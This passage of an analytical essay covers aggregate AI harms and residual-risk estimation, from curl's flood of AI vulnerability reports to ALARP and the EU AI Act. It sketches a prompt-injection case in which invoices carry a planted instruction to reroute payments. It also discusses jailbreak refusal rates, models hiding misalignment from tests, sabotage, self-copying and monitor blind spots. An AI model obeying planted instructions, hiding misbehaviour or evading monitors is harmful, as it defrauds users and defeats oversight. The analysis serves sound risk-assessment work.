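Something other than AI, such as who takes part, could have changed at the same time. But Burtch left out programs that contestants had openly copied, and found much the same pattern among people who had competed before ChatGPT. Code was also more uniform in contests where more programs had comments that looked AI-written, which supports AI as the cause. A ten-point increase in the share of such programs went with a fall of 0.017 in the distance between styles and 0.009 in the distance between approaches, both statistically significant. AI may therefore be narrowing approaches a little too, which complicates the main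 result.

Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something their competitors haven't. Burtch expects more convergence in routine programming, where nobody gains from an unusual solution. The same reasoning applies to the thirty pupils. If they decide on their own arguments and ask the assistant to improve the wording, their essays may sound alike and still disagree. If they ask it for the argument, the assistant supplies the most important part of the essay.

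It is less clear whether uniform code does harm. Kaggle contestants see their scores on one part of the test data, and a hidden part decides the final ranking. In 129 contests, scores fell further on the hidden part when programs were more alike, and severe falls were about twice as common in the contests with the most similar programs. Burtch treats this as an association. Some problems may lead contestants to write similar programs and also make it easy to overfit the visible data. Differences over time account for only 3% to 7% of the variation in similarity, so the comparison is mostly between kinds of contest and can't show much about AI.

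### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

The high correlation between different models' forecasting errors would matter more if people were adopting those errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested this with 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. The study compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023 to see whether the crowd had moved towards the forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave later.

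The crowd's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but both could have been approaching the truth. After controlling for how each question turned out, a gap of 10 percentage points between the crowd and the models was associated with a shift of only 0.23 points towards the models (95% interval −0.27 to 0.73). A gap of the same size between the crowd and the actual outcome was associated with a shift of 0.61 points towards the outcome. The data are therefore consistent with the models having no influence on the crowd, but also with their influence being as strong as that of the truth.

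The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, and would have needed some 500 questions to do so reliably. The dates are a bigger problem, because on 1 February 2023 ChatGPT had been public for two months and none of the three models tested existed yet, so forecasters could not have copied them. Metaculus users also had little reason to copy a model, because their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of the three models. The result is a reasonable description of expert forecasters in early 2023, but it provides very little evidence about people who consult AI now.

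The paper also compared which subjects people and models misjudged. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's bias across five subjects already correlated with the models' bias at 0.87. The models may have learned this bias from human writing. If so, someone who consults a model will often get support for a mistake they were already inclined to make. After ChatGPT, the correlation disappeared, which is the opposite of what would happen if people were copying the models. But with only five subjects, one of which had just six questions in the later period, chance could easily explain the change.

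### More reports than people can check

The best-documented aggregate effect so far is that the programmers who maintain software are overloaded. Security researchers use AI models to search the software for flaws, and the maintainers have to work out which findings matter.

Daniel Stenberg is a maintainer of curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. Early AI-written vulnerability reports to curl described functions and crashes that did not exist. By autumn 2026 most reports were technically correct, but *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that better reports take more time. Each one needs hours or days of assessment, and few include a fix. A filter that removed false reports would therefore leave most of the work.

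In October, curl received about ten new reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly email *Daniel's week* (2026). If each took four hours to assess, the project would need five people working full-time to keep up. Four people would fall behind by two reports a day, regardless of the quality of the reports.

In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced a new curl project rule that people should report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, so that more volunteers could help with them. This means attackers can read about a flaw before there is a fix. Stenberg accepts this for minor flaws because all the key maintainers were overloaded and the project saw no way to avoid it.

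On 5 November, curl received 45 more reports in a single email from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that the project had joined. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts. They found that 41 of the reports identified real problems, of which five were low-severity vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three reports did not describe bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. The project confirmed so few vulnerabilities partly because it had recently raised its bar for what counts as one. The real problems often concerned situations that no user had ever run into, and 11 of the bugs still needed attention two weeks later.

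### Reading Anthropic's ledger

Records that cover many projects show a similar gap, though its size depends on who is counting. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, gives security researchers access to its models so that they can find and fix software flaws. Anthropic publishes a ledger of some of the results. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company reviewed the ledger as it stood on 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the figures:

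| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings that Anthropic reported | 37,966 |
| Findings listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger contains 5,276 findings, about 4% of which are marked fixed. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings and marked 15 more as fixed.

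Slow maintainers are only one possible reason for this. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compares the review with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws as patched, including cases in which maintainers published a fix without answering the report. By that count, about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers have a fix. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. Well over half of the ledger's entries were less than two months old, so some maintainers may not have had time to fix them. Others may have decided, as curl's maintainers did with many reports, that the problem was not urgent.

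Part of the queue is also at Anthropic. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. OSS Scanner sends findings directly to maintainers who ask for them, which moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers.

Even on the more favourable count, people are finding flaws much faster than they are fixing them. This doesn't establish that software has become less safe. Maintainers have fixed real flaws because of these reports, and VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic. An unfixed flaw matters most if an attacker also finds it, and nobody has measured how often attackers find flaws that went unfixed because maintainers were busy with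 other reports.

The overload does fit the definition of a structural risk. Stenberg thinks that if curl had not joined OSS Scanner, somebody else would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. One sender who holds back therefore makes little difference. The same fact gives senders a reason to hurry. In Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company cut the time before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. It argues that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so secrecy protects users for less time. It also recognises that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, and promises to agree on a sustainable pace before sending a project many findings. (The new deadlines don't apply to findings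 that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.)

Overload isn't inevitable. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws that checks each finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. This is one person's account of their own project, and checking everything first limits how many flaws it can report. AI may also speed up later steps, such as writing fixes. Some of the patches OSS Scanner proposed to curl were almost exactly right, though more often a person had to work out the fix.

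### Untested ideas in science

A milder version of the same problem could arise in science. If AI makes it easier to come up with hypotheses but not to test them, testing becomes the bottleneck.

A longer list of untested ideas can help if researchers can tell which ones are promising. A chemist who can do this and has time for ten experiments may do better with 50 ideas than with only ten. But if AI produces plausible ideas faster than anyone can rank them, the extra 40 mostly add work.

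An unfixed flaw can put users at risk, while an idea left on a list harms nobody directly. In both cases, the problem is the amount of work already waiting, which a runtime control cannot measure by checking a single report or hypothesis.

### Gradual effects on users

Harm can also build up within one person's use of AI. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and repeat them, until the user finds it harder to consider any others. Li and colleagues offer this as a possibility to investigate and report no new data.

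Li and colleagues base their argument on a comparison with social media, where checking individual posts also misses much of what matters. Every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole shows someone only one side of an issue. Researchers have found that people who get approval for expressing outrage express more of it later. Li and colleagues think chatbots could create a tighter feedback loop, because a chatbot can write a new reply to the user's latest objection, may remember earlier conversations, and often helps the same person with work, health and relationships.

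The social media research also gives reasons for caution. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and close to zero for the rest, so an average could hide all three groups. Li and colleagues accept that repeated use of AI can be good for people, and cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

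A single survey can't separate these effects. It might show, for example, that young people who use AI as a friend are lonelier than those who don't.

That would not show that AI friendship makes people lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to look for an AI friend. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, that half of them use AI as a friend, and that a quarter of the other 800 do. AI has no effect on anyone in this example, yet the users are much lonelier:

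users: 100 lonely out of 300 = 33%

non-users: 100 lonely out of 700 = 14%

Researchers can separate cause from selection by randomly assigning people to different kinds of AI use. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues that compared ways of talking to a chatbot and types of conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but people who were already struggling may have used it more. A later study that Li and colleagues cite followed people for three weeks and found that sycophantic AI affected how they sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world interactions. This suggests that the style of the replies may cause harm. Neither study lasted long enough to detect changes that take years.

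### Whether structural risks are still theoretical

Stein wrote in *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026) that structural risks of AI agents "are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". Stein's examples include agents flooding government websites or emergency telephone lines, and financial agents causing a bank run by all withdrawing money at once.

The paper collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, and used download counts to estimate how much people used them. Tools that let an agent change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads. Most of the tools for taking action supported medium-stakes work, though tools for financial transactions were growing quickly. The data describe what agents can do but don't measure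 harm, so the sentence about structural risks is Stein's judgement of the literature. That judgement was fair, since few people had looked for such harms and those who did had found little.

The flood of flaw reports in autumn 2026 is the strongest later evidence against the sceptics' view. It resembles the scenario of the overloaded government website, except that the reports overwhelm maintainers instead of officials. People still choose to run the scans behind these reports, so the agents are not acting on their own, and the damage so far is mostly lost time and exhausted maintainers. The more dramatic scenarios, such as the bank run, remain hypothetical in the evidence discussed here. The Kaggle results also give the sceptics some support, because years of heavy AI use in a competitive setting changed the style of people's work much more clearly than its substance.

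### What incident databases miss

Another way to look for harm is to count entries in an incident database, a public list of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Such lists work well for events like an agent deleting a company's live database. Somebody notices, the event has a date, and an investigator can identify the agent, the command and the victim. The effects discussed above are much harder to enter:

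| Harm | When it happened | Which system | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a live database | a known minute | one agent | the company and its customers |
| Flaw reports overload maintainers | over several months | many tools and senders | maintainers, possibly users |
| Chatbot use makes some people lonelier | no particular day | many chatbots | people nobody can identify |

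The harm in the last row is the hardest to detect because it would be a change in a rate. Suppose a city had 100,000 young people and chatbots raised the share who were lonely from 20% to 21%. That would make 1,000 more of them lonely, but interviews could not reliably distinguish them from the 20,000 who would have been lonely anyway. There would be no individual case to report, even though the total harm might exceed that of many incidents in the database.

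Gradual harm is more likely to be recorded if it ends in an event. The months of conversations between ChatGPT and the 16-year-old described earlier became widely known after a death. Conversations that leave someone a little more isolated probably won't make the news. This also limits incident-reporting rules, because a company can report only what it recognises as an incident.

A lack of database entries for a gradual harm is weak evidence that the harm is absent, but it isn't evidence that the harm exists either. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected.

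Researchers can detect a change in a rate only by measuring the same thing repeatedly, ideally starting before the technology arrived. Burtch could do this because Kaggle had kept its contestants' code since long before ChatGPT. No comparable public archive exists for private chatbot conversations, and creating one would carry its own risk. Li and colleagues warn that looking for harmful patterns in someone's use of AI can require a long and sensitive history of what that person has told the AI.

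## How the remaining risk is estimated

A company about to deploy an agent can't wait years for records of harm, so it has to estimate how much risk its controls will leave. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual process, which is to set the scope and criteria, identify what could go wrong, analyse how likely and how severe it is, compare the result with the criteria, and reduce the risk until it is acceptable.

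Identification often produces a risk register, a list of risks with the controls meant for each. Khoo and colleagues want every entry to include the part of the system where the risk starts, the way the system fails and the resulting harm. In their scheme, the failure can be an agent performing badly by itself, an outsider manipulating it, or one of its tools malfunctioning. They suggest keeping only risks that research or case studies support. This excludes nonsensical combinations, but also any risk that nobody has documented yet.

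To get from an entry to an estimate, someone has to write out a causal scenario and put numbers on it. Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and criminals send it invoices with a planted instruction to change the bank account. The agent reads the invoice, follows the instruction and sends the money, and nobody recovers it. The company expects 1,000 attempts a year that would succeed without controls, at an average loss of €2,000. The inherent risk is then an expected loss of €2 million a year. (All these numbers are invented.)

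### Two controls that each miss 10%

The company adds a detector that scans invoices and an employee who approves payments. Each misses 10% of the fraudulent ones. If they fail independently, the employee catches nine tenths of what the detector lets through:

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%, or 10 payments and €20,000 a year

If they always fail on the same invoices, the employee catches none of them:

10%, or 100 payments and €200,000 a year

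Each control's miss rate is the same in both cases, so the company can't find out which estimate is right by testing the controls separately. The misses are likely to be somewhat correlated, because an invoice that closely resembles a real one is hard for both the detector and the employee to catch. With a correlation of 0.3, the two controls would let through 3.7% of the payments, or 37 a year. By comparison, if the detector's miss rate were really 15%, the estimate that assumes independent misses would rise only from 10 payments a year to 15.

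The company can measure the overlap by running both controls on the same test invoices. Suppose the detector misses 20 of 200 fraudulent invoices, and the employee catches 14 of those 20. The best estimate is that 3% get through both. But with a sample of only 20, the employee's true miss rate on invoices the detector misses could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. That puts the remaining risk between about 12 and 54 payments a year, even if the detector's measured miss rate is exactly right. The estimate also holds only if criminals don't adapt their invoices to pass both checks.

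### A residual-risk score for agents

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a score that starts from a failure path, the sequence of steps by which a fault becomes harm. In their warehouse example, corrupted sensor readings corrupt a robot's data, the computation runs late, the robot misses its deadline for stopping, and it may hit something. The formula for the risk on one path is:

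risk = (F × R × E × S × A) ÷ K

| Input | Meaning | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| F | how often the threat occurs | expert judgement |
| R | how reachable the system is along this path | expert judgement |
| E | how easy the weakness is to exploit | expert judgement |
| S | severity of the final consequence | expert judgement |
| A | how far the failure spreads | expert judgement |
| K | how much the controls help | calculated from a model |

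K is the chance of catastrophe within a set time under baseline controls, divided by the chance under the controls being assessed. To calculate it, Karim and colleagues use a Markov model, in which the system moves at given rates between states such as compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. Better detection, for instance, raises the rate of moving from compromised to detected. Someone has to supply these rates, so K also depends on judgement unless there are good measurements.

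For the robot, K is 1.527 and the chance of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds of the fault is 50.6%, which implies about 77% under baseline controls. For a banking agent that processes loan documents, K is 1.339 and the chance of catastrophe is 22.3%, down from about 30%. The final scores are 2,563,283 for the robot and 966,412 for the bank. Karim and colleagues say that the scores are only for comparison and don't represent money or physical damage.

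Even the comparison between the robot and the bank depends mostly on judgement. The robot's score is 2.65 times the bank's, mainly because the product of the values chosen for severity and spread is 2.64 times as high for the robot. The other inputs almost cancel out. Someone who disagreed with the severity and spread values would have little reason to accept the ranking.

Karim and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulations of each case, varying the uncertain inputs. The robot's average score was about 2.6 million, and 5% of its runs exceeded 6.8 million. This range reflects uncertainty about those inputs, but it can't account for failure paths nobody thought of.

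A control on a part of the system outside the path leaves K unchanged, so a deployer can't count an insult filter as protection against a late braking command. Analysts can also weaken one control at a time in the model. Weaker detection and weaker response raised the robot's score most, while weaker detection was the main factor for the bank.

In the invoice example, each control alone has a K of 10. Multiplying the two values gives 100, which is correct if the controls fail independently, but the true combined K is 10 if they fail on the same invoices. Karim and colleagues allow multiplication only when the controls' effects are roughly separable, and warn that overlapping controls need a joint model. They leave overlapping controls in multi-agent systems to future work.

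### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Developers of the most capable models state remaining risk mostly in words. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models, including those it uses only internally, and rates four catastrophic risks after safeguards:

| Risk | Anthropic's rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | very low but not negligible |
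| Automated research speeds up technology dangerously | very low |
| People with few resources make known chemical or biological weapons | very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make new ones | low, with substantial uncertainty |

One of the few numbers concerns how severe sabotage could be. Anthropic gives priority to scenarios in which sabotage would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. This could mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 0.02% to 0.03%, so the figure is little help in judging the size of the risk without a starting probability.

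In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the successor to the sabotage category, from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The rating therefore combines an estimate of the danger with the company's confidence in that estimate, so a reader can't tell whether "low" means a slightly higher probability than before or the same probability with more uncertainty.

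A rating can also assume that a control covers more than it does. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic listed these filters among the safeguards behind its rating. Contractors are presumably less likely than anonymous users to want a weapon, so the gap may have added little risk. But the general effect of such gaps can be large:

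share that gets through = 1 − (share of traffic covered × share caught)

If a filter covers 95% of traffic and catches 99% of the harmful requests that reach it, about 6% of all harmful requests get through. Raising the catch rate to 99.9% would only reduce that to about 5%, because most of the remaining requests never reach the filter.

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI (2026) calls the model its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. That level describes what the model can do, so it is closer to inherent risk than to residual risk. OpenAI also says that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, but a comparison with an older model doesn't give an absolute level of risk.

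OpenAI reports that, on a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI adds separate classifiers and later detection, so 8.5% isn't the share of attacks that would succeed. If a classifier missed 10% of harmful requests, 0.85% would pass both layers if their failures were independent, and up to 8.5% would if the classifier missed every request the model failed to refuse.

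The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to evaluate how likely severe harm is once safeguards are in place, and to "sufficiently" minimise the risk before deploying a highly capable model. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, discussed earlier, is less comparable because it sets out research priorities instead of rating the risk from a particular model.

### One company's share of the risk

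None of the ratings above covers the gradual effects of ordinary use, such as essays becoming more alike or users becoming lonelier. Anthropic says it considers other harms important but deals with them through its usage policy and other research.

Anthropic's February report addresses one kind of aggregate effect by distinguishing marginal risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and a criminal can use any of them. Removing one model would not stop the criminal, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, even though the five together make the crime possible. The second measure includes this danger, but it assumes that every developer resembles Anthropic. Estimating the industry's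 actual risk would require information from the other companies.

### What outside reviewers could check

A company that rates its own risk has a stake in the result, so the evidence available to outsiders matters. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote two reviews of the automated research section of the February report. One covers the report as METR first received it, and the other accounts for expected changes to the public version. METR recommends reading the first, but both include an appendix explaining how they differ.

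METR had access to a private version of the August edition of Anthropic's Risk Report and to extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low and considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the risk is high.

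*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could assess whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence but couldn't examine the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

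### Safety cases and unknown risks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The misalignment section of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same form. It breaks down the overall rating into eight main claims about how likely dangerous misalignment is, how much harm it would do and whether safeguards would stop it.

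One claim is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models make it somewhat unlikely.
- The training processes for the current models make it somewhat unlikely.
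- Tests of the current models make it unlikely.

Several moderate reasons can together support a strong conclusion if each could be wrong without the others being wrong. But much of this evidence comes from researchers looking for bad behaviour and not finding it, which is reassuring only if the models can't hide it. The first of the eight claims is that they can't. If that claim is false, several lines of evidence weaken together, just as one convincing invoice can get past both the detector and the employee.

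The same problem affects Anthropic's argument that it would catch a misaligned model because the model would probably make several harmful attempts. A monitor with an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt would catch at least one of ten 99.9% of the time. But if the monitor can't recognise that type of action, more attempts don't improve its chances. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. That review may find errors in the reasoning, but it is weak protection against a fault that the reviewing model shares.

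Critics object that a safety case can't rule out risks that its writers haven't thought of. Anthropic's argument covers eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself to outside computers. One of the argument's main claims is that this threat modelling is sufficient. The company can show that it searched carefully for other pathways, but it can't prove that none exist.

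Testing can't fully measure the remaining risk. If 10,000 independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 300 per million uses, at 95% confidence. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and can reveal the relevant failure. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Anthropic lists the same possibility among the limitations of its argument.

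Safety cases miss risks that nobody has imagined, as does any other way of estimating risk. Their advantage is that critics can challenge a particular claim, and the company can revise the conclusion when that claim looks weaker, as Anthropic did after the cybersecurity incidents. This makes safety cases worth writing, but it doesn't make a rating of "low" an upper limit on the risk.

### Adding up different harms

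Risks rated in words can't be added to get a total. Four independent "low" risks give about a 4% chance that at least one occurs in a year if "low" means a 1% annual chance, but about 0.04% if it means 0.01%.

Risk estimates can be added together only if they measure the same thing. A company might expect its agent to lose €20,000 to fraud, give 50 customers bad medical advice and wrongly reject 30 job applicants. To calculate a total, the company must decide how much weight to give money, health and fair treatment, and different weights can reverse the ranking of two products. Ziosi and colleagues point out that planning decisions made before the risk analysis determine which impacts are emphasised and how success is measured.

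The estimate also depends on which standard is used to define risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO 31000, a general standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51 considers only harm. A company using the broader definition might offset expected fraud losses with higher sales, although the people who lose money don't receive the revenue. Insurance can also reduce the company's loss without preventing any harm, so Ziosi and colleagues don't count such transfers of risk as mitigation.

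Averages can also hide rare disasters. A guaranteed loss of €1 million a year and a 1% annual chance of losing €100 million have the same expected cost, but in the worst 5% of years the average loss is €1 million for the first and €20 million for the second. Publishing the separate estimates, along with the worst cases, lets readers apply their own weights.

### Scenarios, simulations and expert judgement

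The main difficulty in estimating structural risks is that there may be no agreed scenario and no rate of past events to start from. Some researchers therefore begin by constructing possible chains of events. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) reviewed existing examples and developed two scenarios, about an electricity grid and social welfare. They looked for effects that arise from interactions between agents and that nobody could predict from one agent alone.

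The two scenarios produced five patterns. In the electricity market, trading agents could destabilize prices by copying each other, keep prices high without an explicit agreement, or cause chaotic price movements by following different strategies. Agents in the grid could also develop their own ways of communicating. In the welfare system, interactions between agents could lead to social scoring that nobody had designed.

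Darius and colleagues call the work exploratory. Two scenarios can show how a harm might arise and what to watch for, such as trading agents that increasingly buy and sell at the same time, but not how often the harm would happen. Five patterns from two chosen settings also aren't a representative sample of structural risks.

Simulations can quantify a scenario, but the results depend on the rules that researchers build in. In the hiring simulations described earlier, a shared model left many more applicants without an interview, but it couldn't change how many went without a job when the number of jobs was fixed. The harm in these simulations therefore depends on how the market works, and only data from real employers could show which simulated market is closer to the real one.

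Experts can estimate probabilities when there is no suitable data. Bengio and colleagues, for example, drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give more specific scenarios and forecasts of AI development. A survey shows what the chosen experts believe and how much they disagree, if it reports more than an average. If half of 100 experts put the chance of a bank run caused by AI agents at 1% and the other half put it at 20%, the average is 10.5%, which none of them gave. A large number of experts can also be misleading, because people who have read the same few papers may share the same mistake.

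Forecasts about dated events can be checked later. If an expert gives a 20% chance of a bank run within five years, researchers can score that forecast along with many similar ones, while a prediction that AI will "weaken human relationships" may never have a clear outcome. Surveys of gradual harms are easier to check if they ask about something measurable, such as the share of software flaws that will still be unfixed 90 days after being reported.

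## How law and standards decide whether remaining risk is acceptable

The company whose two controls let through an estimated 37 fraudulent payments a year still has to decide whether to use the agent. To decide, it needs a risk acceptance criterion, which is a rule for whether it may take a remaining risk. The rule has to be set in advance, because a company that has already seen the estimate could set its limit at 40 payments just so that the agent passes.

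### The three zones of ALARP

ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", comes from British workplace safety law. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost in money, time or trouble is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. Britain's Health and Safety Executive later built this idea into a scheme with three zones, and suggested rough limits for a person's yearly risk of death:

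| Zone | Yearly risk of death | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | stop, barring exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | between the limits | reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | below about 1 in 1,000,000 | keep the risk low, usually without further measures |

In the middle zone, ALARP requires more than a cost–benefit test does. Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, and is considering three extra measures that would each prevent harm valued at €100,000 a year. A better alarm costs €80,000 a year, a second nurse to check the rankings costs €150,000, and a complete redesign costs €5 million. A cost–benefit test requires only the alarm. ALARP almost certainly requires the nurse too, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit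 is not grossly disproportionate. A rule to reduce risk "as far as possible" would require all three measures.

The hospital still has to put a price on injuries and decide when the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. British regulators set no fixed ratio for this. ALARP also doesn't specify where the middle zone begins and ends.

### Who sets the acceptable level

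In aviation, the regulator does. European and American guidance for large aeroplanes treats a failure that would destroy the aircraft as acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators started from the historical record, which was roughly one serious accident per million hours, about a tenth of them caused by the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance among them:

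1/1,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

A manufacturer must show that its design meets this figure, and it cannot choose a less strict one. It must also show that no single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

The calculation depends on an agreed definition of a crash, decades of airline accident records, and measurements of how often a valve sticks. AI mostly lacks equivalents. Even in aviation, the figure of 100 failures was a convenient assumption. A regulator could make similar assumptions for the triage system, but would have much less data to check them.

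If no regulator sets an acceptable level of risk, the decision is usually made by the developer, who knows the system best but also earns money by releasing it. A standards body can bring in expertise from many companies, although few of the people at risk sit on its committees. A legislature has the strongest claim to decide what risks the public should bear, but it would struggle to keep technical limits up to date. These bodies can also divide the work. For example, a legislature could name the harms and a regulator could set the numerical limits.

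### What Article 9 requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 leaves most of the decision about remaining risk to the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Article 9 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. These systems include software for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage, as well as safety components in some products.

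The AI Act requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable". The overall risk must be judged separately because many small risks can add up to a large one. Aviation regulators started with a figure for acceptable total risk and used it to set a limit for each failure, but the AI Act gives no figure for either.

Article 9 also ranks measures in much the same order as ISO/IEC Guide 51. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", then add controls for risks that it cannot eliminate, and finally give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. In the hospital, the provider might first make it impossible for the software to send a patient home, then add a runtime control that requires a nurse to confirm low-priority rankings, and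 finally warn that the software is less accurate for infants.

Providers must test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. This resembles the aviation method, except that the provider chooses the thresholds. In most cases outside biometrics and regulated products, the provider also certifies its own compliance. But authorities can investigate later, and they can order measures even against a compliant system if it still presents a risk.

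One paragraph of Article 9 limits its duties to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information, which makes the article much less useful against structural risk. If ten providers' recruitment tools all reject the same qualified applicants, each provider must address its own tool's errors but can do little about the overlap, so all ten could comply while the overlap remains.

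### Whether this amounts to ALARP

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. The final text requires this only as far as "technically feasible", and limits the search for risks to those that are known or reasonably foreseeable. Legal scholars disagree about the resulting standard. Some treat Article 9 as a version of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), in which the uses the Act bans fall in the unacceptable zone and those it leaves unregulated fall in the broadly acceptable zone. Schneeberger and colleagues argue that the changes made cost–benefit analysis possible.

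Ebers objects that the final text generally rules out at least a risk–utility test, in which a system's usefulness can offset its risks. A cost–benefit test determines whether the hospital should pay for one more nurse, while a risk–utility test determines whether a triage system that saves twenty patients a year may harm one. EU medical device law explicitly weighs benefits against risks in this way, but Article 9 has no such wording.

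The wording favours a strict reading for design measures. "Technically feasible" does not mention cost, so taken literally it could require even the €5 million redesign. The European Parliament also proposed an explicit reasonableness limit for this part of Article 9, but the final text left it out. However, the Act aims to support innovation as well as protect people, and a provider that had to make every feasible change might never release anything. Defenders of a cost–benefit reading say the reference to feasibility only expresses a preference for fixing problems through design. A pure cost–benefit test seems hardest to reconcile with the text. ALARP is more plausible, but nobody can be confident about it until courts or official guidance settle the question.

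### A draft standard with no acceptable levels

Fernández, another legal scholar, leaves the question to technical standards. The relevant standard is prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), drafted by a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but explicitly does not specify acceptable levels, so providers still have to decide what is acceptable.

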